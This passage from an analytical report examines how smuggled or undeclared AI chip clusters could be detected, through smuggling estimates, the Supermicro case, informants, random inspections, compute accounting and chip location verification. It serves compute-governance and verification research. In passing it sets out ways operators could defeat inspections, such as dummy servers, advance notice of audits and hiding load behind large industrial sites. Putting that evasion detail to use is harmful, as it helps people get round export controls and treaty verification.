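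Epoch AI's model estimates the total in two ways. In the first, the researchers add up the cases in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100e. They reduce this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scale it up for cases that nobody has found. In the second, they multiply the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, so some sellers advertise, and Epoch AI cites Wall Street Journal reporters who found more than 70 distributors online in 2024. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

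The adjustment for undiscovered cases matters most, but there is little evidence for it. Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders have detected 25% of the diversion, which would mean three undetected chips for every confirmed one. Epoch AI based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

The total also depends heavily on a few discoveries. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on parts of the CNAS estimate, so the agreement between the three groups is weaker support than it looks. Large-scale smuggling seems well established, but none of the medians deserves much weight.

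Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 per accelerator, the difference would pay for 80,000 accelerators. Mismatches like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, so Epoch AI says only that the data is consistent with smuggling.

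A jump in shipments is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Malaysia was also building many legitimate data centers, which would produce the same jump. To distinguish diversion from legitimate growth, a searcher would have to check whether enough servers were running in Malaysia to match the imports.

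### The Supermicro case

The largest smuggling case to reach court concerns servers from Supermicro, an American company that builds them around Nvidia's chips. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. They say that company then had the servers repacked and sent on to China with the help of brokers, including Ting-Wei Sun.

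The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Supermicro's auditors and later used some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

At an assumed $40,000 each, $510 million would buy about 12,750 accelerators. If they were H100s, their servers alone would draw 16 megawatts, and a site housing all of them would need 22 to 26 megawatts with switches and cooling. The true chip count and power draw are probably higher. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 each, and that half were B200s, which use more power than H100s. At that price, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips.

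A few weeks of alleged shipments contained enough hardware for a data center that satellites could probably find. But no public account shows that the chips went to a single site. Epoch AI cites a Chinese seller who told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If buyers split 12,750 chips into lots of 250 and put each lot at a separate site, there would be about 50 sites. Each would need around half a megawatt, far below the size at which satellite images are reliable. A searcher who knows only the size of a shipment therefore can't tell which physical methods will work.

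The case also shows how slow prosecution can be. The charges came ten months after the May shipments, although officials had inspected the buyer before then. A single cluster of 12,750 H100s could have performed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in about seven and a half months.

Much of the case is still unproven. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Chang had not appeared in court by then. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he was still awaiting trial in December. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

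On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases in April, so its list may count some chips twice.

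### What exposed the known cases

The evidence in the published accounts of these cases comes from orders, messages, inspections and counts of equipment. The accounts don't include a warm roof, an electricity record or a satellite image that gave the smugglers away. But investigators don't always reveal how a case began, so a physical clue may have played an undisclosed part.

The Justice Department does not say what first drew attention to the Supermicro buyer. One clue in the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, is that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. That missing capacity is the closest the case comes to a physical signature. A company that buys 10,000 accelerators should have a building with around 20 megawatts of power. A searcher who starts from the purchase can look for that building at a known customer's addresses, which is much easier than searching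 a whole country.

A similar comparison raised suspicions about Megaspeed. Epoch AI quotes a news investigation that found Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or in transit elsewhere. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

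Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that the company had later put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). According to an earlier headline in the same publication, his reason was that Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Huang also said that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened several sales further down the chain.

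Outsiders can do some of this work with public documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips mentioned in six months of government records and in trade data. It says its total is almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips the documents mentioned explicitly.

Sellers have stopped some orders before shipping anything. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, using false buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks blocked the purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. Court records include more than a dozen of the group's message exchanges, including one in which a defendant allegedly told another to remove every reference to China from a sales pitch.

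A big order can attract scrutiny simply because of its size. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia. On a smaller scale, prosecutors in Florida say a sham real-estate company sent 400 A100s, older chips equal to only about 126 H100e, to China in late 2024 and early 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two later attempts by the same group, one involving just 50 H200s, so investigators can find a small shipment once they have identified the people involved.

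Investigating smugglers has a major advantage over physical searches. Catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments through old messages and invoices, whereas a photograph of one small cluster doesn't show where the others are. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking every new chip from the factory would work at any cluster size, because it doesn't depend on finding the finished cluster. They concede that stealing a few chips in transit is easier than stealing thousands. Tracking also can't find chips that went missing before it began, unless those chips can report their own location.

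However, following paper trails requires staff. Gerut reports that most investigations take years and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules, has asked for 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, roughly double its current number. Until it has more staff, the bureau will probably put off smaller cases.

### People who know about the site

Someone has to design the building, install the chillers, connect the servers, pay for them and use them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or informants, and two include monitoring where AI researchers work.

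What people know about a cluster depends on their job. Builders and electricians know the site's address and how much power it has, but may not know what the computers will do. Technicians can count the accelerators and identify their model. Researchers know what they are training but may not know where the chips are. Few of these people will have seen the owner's declarations, so a technician might work at a site for years without knowing that it is undeclared. A searcher may need to combine reports from several people to establish that a site exists, that it holds an AI cluster and that the cluster is breaking a rule.

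Fewer people know about a smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that small facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, which leaves fewer traces. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

chance that someone talks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of people who know about the site, and p is each person's chance of reporting it in a given year. If p is 1%, the chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 5% with five people, 39% with 50 and 99% with 500. Two or three people might know about a server in a closet, while a 20-megawatt building probably takes hundreds of workers.

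The 1% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. In practice, a careful operator would choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little. Fear of punishment would also affect everyone at once, so 500 people in a police state might be less likely to talk than 50 elsewhere.

People have exposed secret programs much larger than a server room. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, though Western intelligence agencies may already have known about it. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded they were working on a bomb. The same inference would be weaker for AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

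Rewards could raise the chance that someone comes forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed similar rewards for reporting export violations. Gerut reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, received a $252 million penalty in February 2026 for illegal shipments to China. At the SEC's percentages, an informant in a case of that size would receive $25–76 million.

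A reward that depends on the penalty works best against a rich company within the government's reach. A front company may have no money left to seize, and a foreign government won't pay the fine. In those cases, a searcher would need a fund that pays for the information itself and a safe way for informants and their families to leave the country.

Outside suppliers may also notice a hidden cluster when it breaks down. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so their operators have to find repairs and spare parts elsewhere. The largest clusters need these constantly, which brings more suppliers and technicians into contact with the site. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well engineers from outside Nvidia can keep such clusters running. The owner of a single server, by contrast, can leave it off until a replacement part arrives.

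## Finding a few missing servers

Suppose a data center has declared 10,000 servers with eight H100s each, and eight of the servers are missing. At full power, those eight would draw about 80 kilowatts of the roughly 100 megawatts drawn by all the declared servers, so the site's load falls by 0.08%. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power could easily be off by tens of megawatts at a site this size, which is hundreds of times that change. The utility's meter is much more accurate, but a meter accurate to 0.2% could still be off by 200 kilowatts, and the load normally varies by even more.

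Even these eight servers could do harm. Their 64 chips are four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty and, at 40% utilization, would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months. The servers could also run two copies of Kimi K3.

If the servers were moved to a new site, they would need about 110 to 130 kilowatts, including switches and cooling, which is less than a supermarket uses. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that heat and electricity use cannot reveal sites below a regulator's reporting threshold, which leaves network monitoring and in-person visits. If the servers stay in the hall and run a different workload, there is no new site to find.

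A searcher with access to the declared site has an easier task. Instead of looking for eight servers that could be anywhere, inspectors can check whether the 10,000 are where they should be and doing what the owner says. Six methods can help with this:

| Method | What it can reveal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers | Which chips should be where | Reports from makers and owners |
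| Random inspection | Missing or replaced servers | Entry to the hall, at short notice |
| Seals and cameras | Servers that someone opened or removed between visits | Permanent equipment in the hall |
| Meters on each rack | Servers that are absent, switched off or unexpectedly busy | Permanent equipment in the hall |
| Records of work | Undeclared jobs | Logs, and a way to check them against the work |
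| Location verification | Chips that have moved far away or stopped answering | Software on the chips and a network connection |

### Keeping a register

A register lists each accelerator's serial number, owner and intended location. The manufacturer creates the entry, and someone has to update it whenever the chip is sold, moved, repaired or scrapped.

Tracking is weakest at resale, because each new owner may know less about the rules than the last. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, however many times it changes hands. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the chip designers or a trusted third party. For chips already in use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests starting with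 owners' reports and having inspectors check them.

Checking chips against a register can only reveal the loss of chips that were registered. An owner who leaves out eight servers at the start will pass every later count, unless someone compares the register with the manufacturer's sales.

### The odds of finding a gap

Inspectors don't have to check every server. They can draw serial numbers at random from the register after they arrive and go to each one. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed sampling AI chips in 2023, mainly to check what they had been used for, and the same arithmetic applies to checking whether they are there:

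chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share of servers checked)^(number missing)

If inspectors check 1,000 of the 10,000 servers, each missing server has a 90% chance of being outside the sample. The chance that all eight are outside it is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the inspectors have a 57% chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

| Servers missing from 10,000 | Inspectors check 300 | Inspectors check 1,000 | Inspectors check 3,000 |
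|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 8 | 22% | 57% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore very good at finding large losses, but it takes many checks to find small ones. Inspectors would need about 4,400 checks for a 99% chance of noticing eight missing servers. Even 1,000 checks, at an assumed ten minutes each, would keep ten inspectors busy for about two working days. Repeated visits would help. If the same eight servers were missing all year, four independent samples of 1,000 would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them missing.

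These odds assume that the register is correct and that the site's staff don't know in advance which servers the inspectors will choose. They also assume that nobody moves servers around the hall during the count, since the inspectors may then see the same one twice. If the staff know the date of the inspection, they may be able to bring the missing servers back in time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes a bill before the US Congress on these grounds, because it lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable safeguard without requiring them to be random or unannounced.

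The inspectors must also be able to tell a working server from a dummy, such as the replicas that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. If inspectors recognized only half of the dummies they examined, the chance of finding at least one of eight would fall from 57% to 34% with 1,000 checks, and from 94% to 73% with 3,000. Even these lower figures may be too optimistic, because they are correct only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If all eight dummies are alike and the inspectors mistake the first for a working server, they will probably mistake the others too, and might find none even if they check the whole hall.

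A serial number on the case is therefore weak evidence. A better check is to switch the server on, read the serial numbers from the chips themselves, and time the chips on a test calculation. This takes longer and requires permission to run code on the owner's machines, which may hold trade secrets. The test should also cover every chip in the server. Taking one chip from each of 64 servers would then be a poor way to avoid detection, because a sample of 1,000 servers would include at least one incomplete server 99.9% of the time.

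A missing server may be away for repair rather than diverted. If 1% of the servers are away for repair at any time, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them and, on average, fewer than one of the eight diverted servers. To distinguish repairs from diversion, the register needs to record repairs, and inspectors need to visit some of the repair shops.

Similar inspections already take place. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there. In the announcement, NVIDIA did not state how many sites it visits or how it chooses which servers to check.

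### Watching the hall between visits

A seal on a server or rack shows the next inspector whether someone has opened it. Cameras at the exits can record equipment leaving, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors count the chips once and then install cameras to make sure that none leave. A complete H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and is hard to carry out unnoticed, so this could in theory catch the removal of a single server, though individual chips are much easier to move.

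Seals are awkward to use in an AI data center because servers need frequent repairs. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of 80,000 chips would have nearly 40 interruptions a day. Staff could fix many of these without touching the hardware, but some would require opening a server, and an inspector would have to supervise the work or replace the seal afterward. If repairs routinely break seals, a broken seal is no longer a useful warning. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things researchers still need to design and manufacture.

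Meters on individual racks solve the measurement problem described at the start of this section. If a rack holds four servers and one is missing, the rack's maximum load drops by a quarter, which even a crude meter can detect. The hall would need about 2,500 meters. Many data centers already measure power at each rack, but the readings belong to the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors would need their own sensors, which researchers might have to develop from scratch.

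A rack meter also gives some information about servers that never left. If a rack declared idle draws 40 kilowatts all weekend, something is running. But the meter can't identify what is using the power or distinguish a missing server from one that is switched off. The meter works best when inspectors can go straight to a rack with a strange reading.

### Checking what the servers did

When servers stay in place but do undeclared work, the best evidence is a record of their work. In a method researchers call compute accounting, the operator logs every job, inspectors verify some of the entries, and both sides total the chip time used. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the available time, too little is left for a forbidden run.

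This method is much better at ruling out a large run than a small one. The 80,000 chips in the example provide about 700 million chip-hours a year, of which eight servers account for about 560,000. If the inspectors' total is uncertain by 1%, the unexplained time is 7 million chip-hours, equivalent to 800 H100s running all year and enough for a run at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. To account for eight servers, the inspectors would need an error below 0.08%, and it's hard to see how they could achieve that. They would have to know how efficiently each job should have run, and an operator who slightly exaggerated a job's running time would free up far more than eight servers.

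Inspectors also need to know that the log entries are true. One way to check is to re-run a random part of a declared job and compare the results. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this would take place in a separate data center that all parties trust not to leak the code, which it calls "a tall order". Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because small differences in rounding can change a model's output. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to cheat a partial re-run.

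Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would rely less on the operator's log. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and inspectors would sample the chips and ask the operator to show which declared training run had produced each snapshot. Suppose 1,000 of the 80,000 chips had taken part in a secret run and each had saved evidence of it. Inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. If the run had used only the 64 chips in eight servers, the chance would be 21%.

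A different approach is to monitor the data that leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that copies all traffic on the cables connecting a cluster to the outside world and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep only the hashes, so they learn nothing about the contents. Later they can demand the original data for any hash and have a secure facility check whether the declared jobs would have produced it. The operator could still run a secret job, but would have trouble getting the results out over the network.

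This has an advantage for small jobs, because the results have to leave through the same cables whether eight servers produced them or 8,000. However, it is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months. The design assumes that someone else is physically guarding the site to prevent anyone from adding another cable, and it does not try to find hidden sites.

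### Telling training from inference

An operator might admit that the chips are busy but lie about the kind of work, for instance by declaring that a training cluster is answering users' questions. Ideally, a sensor could distinguish the two kinds of work without revealing the model.

Power use is the obvious thing to measure. A sensor on a rack could record power swings during training that a utility meter misses, but operators can smooth out these swings in the chips or the rack, so the sensor might record only steady power use. Baker and colleagues propose a more demanding check, in which inspectors would calculate how much power the declared job should draw and compare that with the measurements. They list the calculation as an unsolved research problem.

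Traffic between the chips may be more revealing, because training on many servers requires them to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept this traffic and check it against the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing hardware, but they also consider this analysis an open problem. Overall, they think an operator could probably get around all such devices, and security features built into the chips, until research makes substantial progress.

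*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method that doesn't require inspectors to identify the work. They would divide the hall's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the data that chips exchange in ordinary large-scale training. This looks more practical than classifying every job and, according to the report, is feasible with minor changes to existing technology.

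None of these network methods helps much against a small job. A job that fits on one server sends no traffic to other servers while it runs, so there is none to analyze. Sixty-four chips would fit inside one of the 128-chip groups, and a full group could reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. To find jobs of this size, a searcher has to rely on records, checks inside the chips, or staff who report what they have seen.

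### How location verification works

In location verification, the chips themselves provide evidence of where they are. Most proposals rely on timing a message rather than on GPS, whose signals are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay.

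Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after a landmark sends a request, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the landmark. Several landmarks narrow the area further. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. Over fiber, a round trip between a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 25 milliseconds.

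Checking chips' locations with timed messages works equally well for one chip and for 80,000, since each chip is checked separately. It also finds chips that no physical search could, as long as they are connected and respond as designed. CSET compared several ways of checking a chip's location, including video inspections and chips sent in by mail, and judged timed messages backed by physical inspections to be the most robust and feasible. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

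The location verification method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays CSET's figure secondhand. It could show that eight servers had left Malaysia for China, but not that they had moved across town. That may be enough for an export rule, but a treaty verifier looking for an undeclared room in the same city would need another method.

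A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, but neither does one that is broken or still in its box, so a missing response is only a reason to send an inspector. A chip that repeatedly fails to respond is a better lead than one that misses a single message.

The secret key is a more serious weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Inspectors would need a much larger test before relying on it, because a small test could easily miss an error rate of one in a thousand, which would misidentify 80 of the 80,000 chips in this example.

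Estimates of the cost vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its version includes physical inspections, which may explain part of the difference.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates verifying where a chip is from verifying who uses it and for what. Even a perfect location check does only the first, so a rented chip that stays in its declared building passes no matter who is renting it.

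### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The customer installs Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free and also monitors chip health. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* described an early version that, according to Reuters, estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. At the time, Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could determine location.

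The company now promotes it for that purpose. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for non-U.S. "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that three days later, Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips.

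The software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. If these were all B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or half a percent of the roughly 50 million that Epoch AI's growth rate implies for the end of 2026. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or listed the chips it covers, and the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the two newest generations. The H100s in this section's example are older, so the tool could not verify them in this way.

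Fleet Intelligence also depends on the customer's cooperation. An honest neocloud can use it to show BIS that its chips are in place. A neocloud that had sold eight servers would have to explain why they had stopped reporting only if someone compared the reports with a full list of its purchases.

Congress is considering a broader requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have safeguards that can detect diversion. FastDemocracy's bill record, *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the Supermicro indictment a week earlier had given the effort new urgency.

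The bill does not necessarily require location verification. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists timed messages as one option, alongside on-site audits and certifications from American companies that control the chips. Rehman finds that the March 2026 version also lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods. The rules could therefore require anything from continuous checks on every chip to an annual count on a date the owner knows.

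The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Nvidia decided two weeks later to require its own tool, which makes his account more believable.

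Supporters are trying to pass the bill as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always approves. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news item republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), reported that senators planned to include it in a package of amendments. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed different versions of the defense bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares. The chip provisions were still under negotiation in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

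The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply to chips being exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would do little to help find servers that smugglers have already moved.

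## Where the threshold lies for one site and for many

A searcher can combine satellite images, electricity records, sales data and informants, and a cluster that escapes one of these may not escape the others. Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most systematic attempt to estimate a combined detection threshold. They conclude that searchers can mostly detect sites of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If operators are hiding their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they expect a site at the top of that range to be difficult to conceal.

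The second estimate means that a search that found nothing would not prove that no hidden site existed. It doesn't mean that a hidden site of 50,000 chips would probably escape detection.

### How much evidence supports the two estimates

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single study, Clymer's small test of a program that recognizes data centers. One study is enough to show that sites of that size can be detected, but not that smaller sites escape detection. Since 10 megawatts would run only 5,000 to 7,000 H100s, the same test could also support a threshold in that range.

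The program's task was also easier than a real searcher's, because it only had to distinguish data centers from other buildings, not pick out the ones with undeclared AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten base the range of 10,000 to 100,000 on the ways an operator could suppress each signature, and no experiment supports it. They use the roughly one million H100e without a known owner as a loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They say that the effect of concealment "carries large uncertainty".

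The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a possible AI deal between the two countries. The remaining 1.5% of about 50 million H100e is 750,000, enough for seven clusters of 100,000. In a discussion of *additional research for plan a*, one commenter gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection.

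### Whether anyone could hide a large data center

Published opinions on this question seem to contradict each other. Rahman writes that "frontier-scale datacenters cannot be hidden" because they use too much power and space. Baker and colleagues write that by early 2025 the leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips. Two hundred thousand H100s in one place would need 340 to 400 megawatts. Epoch AI has repeatedly found sites of that size from public sources, though their owners weren't hiding them.

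*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. The cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and might go unnoticed in one of the roughly 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A state also has unusual sources of power. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

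The report adds that searching for data centers would waste much of the inspectors' time. When the report was written in 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, and some data centers hold classified government networks that no state would open to foreigners. Chips come from fewer than 20 factories. The report therefore argues for tracking chips but ultimately recommends monitoring both. It also says that looking for data centers may be enough when a government is only policing its own companies.

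Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about verification as a whole. They describe six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, fully developed, should be able to verify compliance without the others. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements to these layers because they think an operator could get around them even if searchers used them well. They still see some value in forcing the operator to try. For example, a state that put its data center under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building underwater data centers, and someone there could report it.

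Their optimism has two conditions. The three technical layers need years of research, so only the three that rely on people are available soon. Every part of the system also has to work, because an operator will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Excellent monitoring of declared sites would achieve little if nobody looked for undeclared ones.

| | Size considered | Opponent | Conclusion |
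|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | One frontier-scale data center | A well-funded developer | It can't stay hidden |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Sites of about 5,000 chips, perhaps many of them | A well-resourced state | The state could hide each one, so track the chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips in total, in one place or many | A determined state | Layered evidence could eventually be enough |

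Much of the apparent disagreement comes from these different assumptions. A state might well be able to hide 5,000 chips but not 200,000. The open question is whether a capable state could hide a single site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and the published studies contain no case of a searcher finding or missing such a site.

The searcher's access may matter more than the size of the cluster. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a government searching its own country with grid data it trusts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts. Parshall assumes that this load would go unnoticed only behind the meter of a customer that uses at least five times as much power. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are that large, all in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking, and inspectors could visit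 every one. For a cluster of about 2,000 chips, Parshall estimates fewer than a thousand possible hosts, which inspectors could still feasibly visit.

These counts leave out sites that generate their own power specifically for the cluster, and the five-times rule is only an assumption. If a cluster could hide behind a customer only twice its size, inspectors would have many more places to check. But the analysis suggests that there is no single threshold:

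- **An outsider with satellite images** can expect to find most unconcealed sites above 5,000 to 10,000 H100s. If a state is hiding the site, the outsider can't count on finding it even at several times that size.
- **A government searching at home**, with meter data and the right to enter buildings, can probably find a concealed cluster of a few thousand chips.

### Why most leads are false

Pilz and Heim estimate that as many as 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts. Suppose one of them is a hidden AI cluster, and a searcher has a method with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The method would probably flag the cluster, but it would also flag about 300 innocent sites. The chance that any particular flagged site is the cluster would be only 0.3%:

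0.9 / (0.9 + 300) = 0.003

If a second method had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first method's, it would clear 99% of the 300 innocent sites on the list, leaving about three.

| Methods that must all flag the site | Chance of flagging the hidden cluster | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 300 | 0.3% |
| Two | 81% | 3 | 21% |
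| Three | 73% | 0.03 | 96% |

Requiring all three methods to flag a site shortens the list, but it raises the chance of missing the cluster from 10% with one method to 27%. A searcher who would rather make wasted visits than miss the cluster could instead investigate every site that either of two methods flags. That would raise the chance of finding the cluster to 99% but produce about 600 false leads.

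The number of look-alikes matters as much as the accuracy of the method. If the searcher only had to consider the roughly 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts, the first method would produce just ten false leads.

A tip can shorten the list further. If an informant narrowed the search to 30 buildings and one of them held the cluster, the same method would produce 0.3 false leads on average, and a flagged building would have a 76% chance of being the right one. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), nuclear inspectors also rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which they combine with their own limited information to look for secret facilities.

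### Why methods often fail together

The table assumes that the methods' errors are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose a searcher flags 300 innocent sites because of their cooling equipment, and 100 of them are cryptocurrency mines. A thermal camera would flag all 100 again, since a mine is just as hot as an AI cluster. If the camera cleared 99% of the other 200, about 102 false leads would remain instead of three, and the chance that a flagged site was the real cluster would still be below 1%.

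Different methods can also miss the same cluster. A site with 100 chips has ordinary air conditioning, an unremarkable electricity bill and few staff, so its small size weakens every signature. Concealment has a similar effect, because a government that controls the utility can probably also close its airspace and frighten potential informants. If two methods each find 90% of clusters and the same precautions defeat both, using them together still finds only 90%, rather than the 99% expected if their misses were independent.

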